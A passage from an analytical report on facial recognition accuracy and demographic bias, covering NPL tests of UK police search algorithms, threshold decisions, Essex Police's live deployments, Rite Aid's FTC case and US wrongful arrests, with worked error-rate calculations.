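| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
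| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| TPIR, everyone | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

The press quoted the FPIRs at a threshold of 0.80, and the figures match NPL's tables: 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%. FPIR also differed by age, at 0.1% for people over 41 and 5.2% for people in their twenties. NPL analysed this threshold because the differences there were large enough to test for statistical significance. It did not say which threshold the police used.

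Wilding and Boffey write that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the 0.1% is very uncertain. The rate for all white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, which is what one would get if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive. The ratio between Black and white women falls to 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and to 5 at 0.70, where both rates are based on many more errors. But the gap in percentage points widens, and at 0.70 nearly three-quarters of the searches for Black women returned a stranger.

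At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed more people. It returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. At 0.85 the FPIR differences were too small for NPL to call significant, and overall TPIR was still 97.4%. On these photographs, a threshold of about 0.85 would have removed most of the differential with little loss in TPIR.

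### From pairs to searches

The network gives higher similarity scores to strangers from some groups than from others, which raises their false match rate (FMR). How often a search then returns a stranger depends on how many similar people are in the gallery. The chance that none of N independent comparisons produces a false match is (1 − FMR)^N, hence the formula from the first section:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

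Most false matches are between people in the same group, so a rough estimate can use the number of gallery members in the probe subject's group as N and the rate within that group as FMR. With 10,000 such members, an FMR of 1 in a million gives an FPIR of about 1%, and an FMR 25 times as high gives about 22%. The table extends the example to larger galleries.

| Members of the person's group in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | FPIR at an FMR of 25 in a million | Average number of false matches |
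|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 22% | 0.01 and 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 92% | 0.1 and 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1 and 25 |

In the largest gallery, the FPIRs differ by a factor of only 1.6, because no rate can exceed 100%. The difference between the groups still shows in the length of the candidate list. Reporting only the FPIR for a very large gallery would make the algorithm look fairer than it is.

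Gallery composition also complicates NIST's demographic test of identification algorithms, because the eight groups in its gallery differ greatly in size. Even if all the groups had the same low FMR, the formula would give a person from the largest group almost nine times the FPIR of a person from the smallest. NPL avoided this problem by balancing its gallery, which makes the groups comparable but the gallery unlike the real database.

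The PND has about 105 times as many photographs as NPL's gallery, and a different mix of people. NPL cites arrest figures from the early 2020s in which Black women make up 1% of arrests, Asian men 7% and white men 69%. If the 19 million custody photographs had the same mix, about 190,000 would show Black women and 1.4 million would show Asian men. NPL's FPIRs at 0.80 correspond to FMRs of about 3.5 in a million for Black women and 1.8 in a million for Asian men. For the larger gallery, the formula gives FPIRs of about 49% for Black women and 92% for Asian men. Asian men now have the higher FPIR instead of Black women, although the algorithm and the threshold are the same.

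These percentages are not forecasts, because the PND's mix of faces may differ from that of recent arrests, and NPL's rates for both groups have wide margins of error. Many people also have several photographs in the gallery, so the comparisons are not independent. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not follow the formula. For example, an algorithm can adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search, which weakens the link between gallery size and false matches. An operator therefore has to measure the FPIR on a gallery like its own rather than calculate it from an FMR.

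The results also depend on who is in the probes. With equal numbers of probes from each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.70, NPL found that 34% of non-mated searches returned somebody. When it reweighted the probes to match the arrest figures, this fell to 13%. White men then supplied 69% of the probes and 29% of the top-ranked strangers, while Black women supplied 1% of the probes and 9% of the top-ranked strangers. NPL concludes that the make-up of the probes can affect who ends up on candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. This is true of the number of people from each group on the lists, but Black women's share of the top-ranked strangers was still much larger than their share of the probes.

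A false match can harm those strangers, because police may investigate the person the software suggests. The suspect in the CCTV picture loses nothing if that person is someone else.

### The threshold goes up, then down

Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who saw documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates the country's forces. The NPCC ordered an increase in the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later report by the policing inspectorate, gives slightly different dates, with the NPCC telling chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowering the threshold again later that month.

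While the higher threshold was in force, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The NPCC's documents, as quoted by Wilding and Boffey, acknowledge that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex but describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced results of limited benefit.

The police have a reasonable argument for a low threshold. A missed match may mean they fail to identify a suspect, whereas a wrong candidate only takes up an operator's time if the operator rejects it. The Home Office stresses that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and both must treat it as intelligence and look for corroboration. If these checks worked perfectly, extra candidates would do little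 harm. The checks depend on how well people spot a wrong match between two similar faces, and later cases from the United States bear on that.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many suspects the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the TPIR by only seven percentage points. The fall in practice may have been much larger because most of the searches that stopped returning candidates had been returning only strangers. Or true matches may score far lower on CCTV stills than on NPL's sharp, well-framed pictures, so the higher threshold excluded many of them. NPL notes that scores can change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting to suit.

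The lost leads probably included both false positives and correct matches. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate reported that the higher threshold reduced both. Finding the proportions would require sampling searches from before and after the change and establishing which candidates were the right people. Without such a study, forces could count the leads they had lost but could not tell how many were correct.

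Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that incorrect matches divert police resources. His second point holds even for someone who cares only about catching offenders, because officers who pursue a wrong candidate have less time for other leads.

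The public learned of the findings on 4 December 2025, about fifteen months after police chiefs did, when the Home Office published NPL's report. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office did disclose that at the police's operational setting the algorithm returns the true match, if there is one, in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, the TPIR is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the operational setting appears to be about 0.80 or lower, the range where the FPIR differs most between groups.

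### The replacement algorithm

By then the Home Office had chosen a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and custody photographs. The right person came first in all 3,513 mated searches. On Idemia's scale, which is unrelated to Cognitec's, the lowest mated score was 3,981 and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero for every group.

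Outside that range, differences between groups appear. The table compares the two algorithms' FPIRs, in per cent, at thresholds where their overall rates are similar.

| Person in the probe | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| White | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Asian | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Black | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Black women | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Black men | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The Idemia algorithm's errors are spread far more evenly across groups, partly because it makes more errors on white people at this setting. NPL did not find the remaining differences statistically significant, though with about 400 volunteers it could easily have missed a moderate one. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the TPIR was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women, a statistically significant difference.

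NPL's perfect score also depends on the conditions of the test. NPL identified the range of ideal thresholds from the same images on which it reports the results, and new images could produce scores that change that range. The absence of false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the searches were independent, that result would be consistent with a true FPIR of up to about 0.08%, which the formula turns into about 8% in a gallery 105 times as large with the same mix of people. The real uncertainty is greater because the probes came from only 401 people. Poor CCTV pictures would probably also lower the mated scores, perhaps below 3,051, in which case no threshold would separate all the true matches from the false ones.

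This doesn't make Idemia's algorithm a bad choice, since it did far better than Cognitec's on the same data. But the Home Office has described the result more strongly than NPL did. The Home Office's December 2025 summary accurately stated that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

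The replacement has also taken longer than planned. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but that November it publicly promised forces access from 2027.

### What inspectors found

The Home Secretary asked the policing inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), to examine retrospective searches. Its 2026 report bears on the police's defence that human review makes a low threshold safe. HMICFRS's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the technology a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately, but reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*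 adds that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

Biometric Update describes a Home Office survey of 779 PND users that is consistent with this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

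Forces have also done little checking that could reveal mistakes. National rules require them to audit 1% of their search records. According to NPCC figures quoted by LBC, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the PND, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none.

By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a PND face search, according to NPCC documents reported by Wilding and Boffey. With so few audits, this is weak evidence that there were none. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, gives two examples of wrongful arrest, a man whom police held for nine hours and a roofer whose case went to court, but it does not identify the algorithm involved.

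The inspectors also found custody photographs in the searchable gallery that forces should have deleted, and there may be many of them. Merseyside Police have about 300,000 photographs overdue for deletion and have held back from using face recognition because of them, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Each overdue photograph in the gallery increases N in the formula and puts someone who should not be there at risk of a false match.

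Big Brother Watch accepts that retrospective searches may have a place under limits like those on DNA and fingerprints, but it objects to the police continuing to use the current algorithm at "biased settings" with so few safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, raised related concerns after auditing five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The regulator wants forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* notes that the regulator found lower compliance in retrospective searches than in live face recognition.

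One of HMICFRS's 16 recommendations is that the NPCC should decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must record about their searches, so that they can assess the outcomes. These records would help settle the 2024 argument, because they could show how often a candidate who scored between the two thresholds was the right person.

### The planned law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police would have to use technologies that have passed rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

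A duty to test would not by itself have changed what happened in 2024, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test that had found the problem. The dispute was over the threshold, and the police, who wanted more candidates, also set it. Whether the new law would prevent a repeat depends on who controls the threshold and whether they must publish it.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail on several of these points. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how national technical and operational standards will emerge, who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. Commenting on the PND case a year earlier, he told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires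 the timely publication of relevant research.

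## From controlled test to public space: live watch lists in Essex and at Rite Aid

In live face recognition, cameras film people as they walk past, and software searches a watch list for each face. Few passers-by are on the list, so nearly every search is non-mated. Essex Police, the force for a county north-east of London, began regular deployments in August 2024 after a trial in 2023. Officers park a marked van in a busy street and load a watch list made for that deployment. The lists average about 2,000 people who are wanted, missing or subject to court orders. When a passer-by's score against someone on the list reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert. An operator compares the two pictures, and if they seem to match, officers approach the person.

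### A number from another company's scale

Essex Police uses software from the Israeli company Corsight. In an early equality impact assessment, which sets out how a policy may affect different groups, the force said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives equitable. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of NeoFace, an NEC product that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

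*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the test of NEC's NeoFace software. At its default threshold of 0.6, NeoFace recognised 89% of the watch-listed people who walked past, and the expected false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives affected more Black people than Asian or white people, and the imbalance began to be statistically significant. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above.

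All of this applies to scores from NEC's network. Corsight trained a different network with its own scale, so 60 on that scale need not give the error rates that NEC's software gives at 0.60. NPL later tested Corsight's software too. At 60 it recognised 87% of the people on the list and, in a rough comparison for a list of the same length, produced about a sixth as many false alerts as NEC's did at 0.60. Borrowing NEC's number would therefore have done little harm, but Essex could not have known that in advance, and NEC's results gave it no more reason to choose 60 than 30 or 90.

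The force eventually used a threshold of 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a later version of the document written by the officer who authorises deployments, says the force tried the system on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities in July 2024. It recorded no false positives at 45 and chose 55 to be safer. But a few hundred searches would probably produce no false positives even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, which would be far too high for a van that scans tens of thousands of faces in a day.

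Essex also relied on figures that its supplier attributed to NIST. In those figures, Corsight's false match rate (FMR) ranged from 0.0005 for white women to 0.0011 for Black women, supposedly the smallest difference of any algorithm tested. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST has no information to support the company's claims.

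Even if the figures are right, they apply to a threshold that would be unusable in a street. With an FMR of 0.001 and a list of 2,000 people, the formula linking gallery size to FPIR implies that about 86% of passers-by would trigger a false alert. Live use needs an FMR about 100,000 times lower, and the ratio between groups can be much larger at such strict settings.

### A replay of five summer days

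The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests Corsight's software on the recordings made for the NEC test. The recordings show the same 401 volunteers whose pictures NPL used to test the Police National Database algorithms. In July and August 2022, they walked through crowds in London and Cardiff while police ran live face recognition. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, for 3,988 passes in all. NPL ran the recordings through Corsight's software twice, once with the volunteers' portraits on the watch list and once without them. Both times, the list included about 180,000 custody photographs of other people.

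The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR), counted over mated passes, and the FPIR. The last two columns are NPL's estimates for shorter lists.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts | FPIR, 180,000 images | FPIR, 18,000 images | FPIR, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
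| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

NPL derived the widely quoted rates of 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 57,000 from seven false alerts, by dividing the measured rate of 0.17% by 10 and 100. Scaling this way is reasonable when the rates are small and the shorter list contains the same kinds of people and photographs. But three volunteers accounted for all seven alerts, and the 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. The true rate for a list of 18,000 could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,500, or much lower than 1 in 5,700.

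NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 55, but with only seven false alerts, the test could hardly have detected any. At 50, the FPIR was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. With 18,000 images on the list, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping the FPIR below 1 in 1,000. With 1,800 images, the same software at the same threshold would meet that guidance for every group.

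### Half the actors in Chelmsford

Essex Police also commissioned a field experiment from the University of Cambridge. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans that were on duty in Chelmsford. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey published the results in March 2026. At the force's threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watch list, according to Biometric Update. NPL's figure at the same threshold was 89%.

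Neither chance nor the length of the watch list can explain a gap of nearly 39 percentage points. If each actor counts as one independent observation, the standard error of the Cambridge figure is about 3.6 points, and NPL's was 0.9 points. NPL's watch list was also far longer than any that Essex has used, and adding strangers to a list can only make it harder for the system to return the right person.

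The enrolment photographs are a more promising explanation. NPL used custody-style portraits of the volunteers, taken without glasses or masks on the same day as the walks. A real watch list includes custody photographs that may be years old and family snapshots of missing people. A test with older or poorer photographs would probably find fewer people.

NPL's organisers also helped the cameras by asking volunteers to pass through the right area, not to look down at their phones as they approached, and not to bunch into one large group. NPL explains that it wanted to measure accuracy on faces the system processed, while some people in a real crowd hide their faces, on purpose or by accident. The Cambridge team set out to replicate a real deployment, and one of its research questions was whether obstructed faces accounted for differences between groups.

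Light and crowding matter too. NPL's recordings come from bright, sunny days, and the TPIR still varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Light and crowding would need to have a much larger effect in Chelmsford in February to explain the whole gap. The cameras also differed, and Essex's software had to work live. Mansfield notes that live systems may skip some faces or video frames to keep up with the crowd, whereas software processing a recording can take longer.

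After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed the day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. Jennings reports that the software repeated its five original alerts, four of them correct, and added four more. Staff thought the new pictures appeared to show people on the list, but could not be certain. If they were right, half of the eight people the software recognised at 40 had scored below 55, compared with only about one in sixteen in NPL's test. Eight people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that mated scores were lower in Essex than on NPL's recordings, which would produce a gap like the one between the two studies.

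This affects the choice of threshold. The Cambridge team recommended a lower one. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told Essex that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, which might not be worthwhile. Both figures come from NPL's recordings, and the 0.23% applies to a watch list of 180,000. For a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 0.0026 percentage points, or one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. The gain would also be larger than 1.7 points if many mated scores in Essex fall just below 55. Taylor may still be right, but weighing the gain against the extra false alarms requires scores from Essex's own cameras and watch lists.

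### Who benefits from a missed match

Both studies found that the software recognised Black men best. Jennings reports that in the Cambridge experiment it identified about ten more Black people than white people in every hundred, a statistically significant difference. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote Bland as saying that offenders' chances of being identified "are greater if you're Black". An offender whom the system misses goes free for the moment, so a lower TPIR benefits a group's offenders but makes society less likely to catch them.

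In NPL's test the TPIR was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, but the variation across all six groups of ethnicity and sex was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the Cambridge result. The 7.8-point gap is about three times its standard error, although choosing the best and worst of six groups after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. NPL adds that more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best recognition conditions, which explains some of the gap.

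False alerts were rare in Chelmsford. Jennings reads the Cambridge report as showing no disparity in them. But Wilding and Booth write that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, though a quarter of the actors were, and that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If the six errors were independent and unrelated to race, four or more would involve Black people about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of a disparity, but the sample is very small.

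### Four false alerts in 2.6 million faces

By February 2026 the force had counted 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. Jennings gives a cause or description for each false alert.

In the Southend false alert of October 2024, someone had loaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph. Corsight changed the software to refuse such images, but on 18 August 2025 it still accepted a file of 1.9 kilobytes, which produced another false alert. Five days later, the software matched a photograph of reasonable quality to a stranger who looked much like the person in it. The score was 55.19, barely over the threshold. The fourth false alert, on 26 August, involved a profile view of a missing child. The file was large and the stranger again looked very similar, but the score was much higher, at 75.46.

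No stranger in NPL's test scored above 61, so a threshold of 63 would have prevented every false alert in that test, but it would not have prevented this one. NPL's enrolment photographs were all custody pictures, which show people from the front, so the test did not measure how strangers score against photographs taken in profile.

One bad image can dominate the error rate of an entire list. When FMRs are tiny, the FPIR is approximately the sum of the FMRs of the images on the list:

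FPIR ≈ FMR₁ + FMR₂ + … + FMR_N

If a watch list holds 2,000 good photographs and each matches a random stranger once in 100 million comparisons, the list's FPIR is 1 in 50,000. If staff add one blurred image that matches strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, perhaps because it has lost the details that distinguish the person from others, the FPIR rises sixfold. A rule about which images staff may load can therefore affect the FPIR more than a small change in the threshold.

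The force counted far fewer false alerts than the roughly 50 that NPL's rate implies for 2.6 million faces and a list of 2,000 people. A mostly white crowd could explain much of the difference, because at a threshold of 45 the FPIR for white volunteers was a tenth of the overall rate. The overall rate in Essex would then look low even though passers-by from other groups faced a higher risk of a false alert. The van may also have counted some people more than once, or staff may not have recorded every false alert that an operator dismissed.

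The public figures raise doubts about the record-keeping. On its website, Essex Police reports the same four false alerts and 76 deployments but "more than 108,000 faces", about a twenty-fourth of the number in Jennings's document. It puts the risk of a false alert at less than 0.2%, which it equates to fewer than one in 57,000 faces, although 0.2% is one in 500. It also blames all four errors on poor-quality images, which contradicts Jennings's account of the two in late August.

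The website's results for sixteen individual deployments list 145 alerts, all marked correct. The site lists no intervention for 26 of them. Operators may well have judged these correctly from the pictures, but if nobody spoke to the person, the match was never confirmed. The site also lists one incorrect intervention for a deployment where it lists no incorrect alerts.

### The pause and the audit

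Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, the day of the fourth false alert. Jennings gives the false alerts as the reason and also mentions the Cambridge findings. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes the pause only to the Cambridge findings. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit it had carried out in November. The regulator wrote that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks and had to reduce them before continuing.

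The audit examined data protection, not error rates, and gave the force's live face recognition a "reasonable" level of assurance. Essex had run a trial on police officers in July 2024, which Big Brother Watch overlooked when it accused the force of having "deployed a system they had not even tested". But when the force began using the software, it had no independent test of it on British streets.

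ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that an independent committee advised Essex to bring the Cambridge and NPL teams together to work out why their results differed. The force says it has used both reports to revise its procedures. It now requires faces on the watch list to be at least 100 pixels wide, and live faces must reach 60 pixels before the software searches for them, up from 50. Corsight has also modified the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups. The earlier tests may therefore no longer describe it, even though the threshold is still 55.

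Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement that the software had scanned 353,000 faces since then without a false match. The force's earlier rate would have produced about half a false alert, on average, in that many faces, so the sample is too small to show that the changes worked.

### Rite Aid's "persons of interest"

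Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, described the programme in a court complaint in December 2023. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them.

According to the complaint, the watch list held tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. The company did not test the software's accuracy before launching it or monitor how often alerts were wrong afterwards. When the software raised an alert, staff might follow the customer around the shop, ask them to leave or call the police. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

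The FTC had no records of accuracy, so it had to infer errors from alerts that could not all be correct. One enrolled image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days, in cities from New York to Los Angeles. The complaint describes thousands of false matches in all. Inferring errors this way misses any false alert that was geographically plausible, and it cannot provide an FPIR.

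Rite Aid also installed face recognition unevenly. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with face recognition were, so shops in other areas were about six times as likely to have it. Customers there would have faced more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, and the FTC alleged that false matches were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

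The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. This gives a passer-by's risk of a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which, as in the earlier example of label shift, depends on how many wanted people walk past. If F people who are not on the list and M people who are on it pass the camera,

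share of alerts that are wrong = F × FPIR / (F × FPIR + M × TPIR)

The table gives both rates for Essex, using the counts in Jennings's document.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | Wrong | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, 76 deployments | 2,586,230 | 354 | 4 | 0.00015% | 1.1% |
| Southend, 19 October 2024 | 39,401 | 5 | 1 | 0.0025% | 20% |

Over all 76 deployments, a passer-by had about a 1 in 650,000 chance of causing a false alert, but about one alert in 89 was wrong. On the day in Southend, the chance was about 1 in 39,000, and one alert in five was wrong. The Southend figures rest on a single error, which is too few to estimate either rate well, but the two rates differ by a factor of nearly 8,000.

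Confusing the two rates has caused arguments since the first British trials. The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap, but also of dubious* (2019) reports that University of Essex researchers found only 8 of 42 matches correct in the Metropolitan Police's trials, so 81% were wrong. Mansfield cites an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000 for earlier versions of NEC's software. A system can easily have both rates if wanted people are rare in the crowd.

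The share of wrong alerts is also a poor way to compare algorithms, because a force can lower it by parking the van where more wanted people walk past, and because it leaves out the people the system misses. A force that wants the public to judge its results needs to publish the number of faces scanned and every alert with its outcome, and to estimate the TPIR by sending volunteers past the cameras.

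### The same software in different hands

Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford University distinguish domain shift from institutional shift in *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Domain shift is a difference between the images used to develop or test a system and the images it processes in use, such as the difference between studio portraits and pictures taken from a van. Institutional shift is a difference in how organisations use a system. Two police forces with the same software and similar crowds could still get different results if they choose different thresholds or their staff respond differently to a match.

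When British police forces raised the threshold on the Police National Database, far fewer searches returned a possible match, even though the algorithm had not changed. Rules for enrolling images are also a form of institutional shift, but they cause domain shift as well because they change the images themselves. Rite Aid allowed blurred pictures onto its watch list, while Essex now rejects small ones. Using the same software would therefore not be enough to give the two organisations the same error rates.

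Tests of algorithms usually leave out the human operator. NPL states that its evaluation does not cover operators' ability to correct bias, and Essex Police presents operator review as an extra safeguard. But at least three of the force's four recorded false alerts led officers to approach the wrong person. If the record is complete, operators caught at most one of the four.

The software and the operator tend to make the same mistakes, since strangers whose faces the software scores as similar often look alike to people too. As a hypothetical example, suppose that raising the match threshold cuts false alerts from 100 to 10. If operators reject 90% of the false alerts at the looser threshold but only half of the close lookalikes that remain at the stricter one, the number of people wrongly stopped falls only from 10 to 5. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face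 recognition* (2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that reviewers' success depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. An operator's accuracy with one system therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

Staff also respond to alerts differently. Essex officers are supposed to confirm a person's identity before taking further action, so a false alert may delay someone for a few minutes and embarrass them. Rite Aid employees could throw a customer out of the shop based on an alert. The same FPIR can therefore correspond to different harm in the two places.

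## Surveillance images searched against portrait galleries: the US wrongful arrests

Essex Police's software raises no alert when nobody reaches the threshold, but police looking for an unknown suspect after a crime can search without a threshold and always get candidates. In the United States the probe is often a still from a surveillance camera, showing someone who did not pose and may have been trying to hide. The gallery holds mugshots and driving licence photographs of people who faced the camera in good light. Some of these searches have led police to arrest people who had nothing to do with the crime.

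### Three arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after face recognition software matched his photograph to a surveillance image from the scene. The Federation of American Scientists prints the two pictures side by side and says a human has a hard time telling whether they show the same person. Police followed the match with a photo line-up and then held Williams for about thirty hours.

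Robert Dillon's case began in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. WIRED's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools* reports that the probe image was a phone photograph of a computer screen showing the suspect. Police noted a "93 percent match on facial features" with Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away.

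WIRED identifies the system as FACES. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs FACES, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, FACES uses algorithms from Idemia. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an Idemia algorithm, perhaps a different version, on good portraits, the algorithm ranked the right person first in every search where that person was in the gallery.

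Dillon is suing the police. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigating officer showed a line-up containing Dillon's photograph to a witness who had not seen the crime. It also alleges that the officer's application for an arrest warrant did not mention the poor quality of the probe or a search of licence plate readers that had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer at the restaurant, but Dillon told police he had never been to the town. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

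Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent much longer in jail. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran images from surveillance video through face recognition software. The software returned Lipps as a "potential suspect with similar features", as West Fargo's police chief put it in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026). West Fargo uses Clearview AI, which collects face images from the internet. A Fargo detective then compared the video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and she became a suspect.

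Lipps was in jail from July until Christmas Eve, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her lawyer obtained bank records showing she had been buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. By then she could not pay her bills, and she lost her house, her car and her dog.

Police in neighbouring West Fargo had also received Lipps's name from the same software in a similar case, but they did not seek her arrest. According to KSJB, a local radio station, they did not charge her because they considered the software's identification insufficient evidence.

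### Fifteen known cases and no error rate

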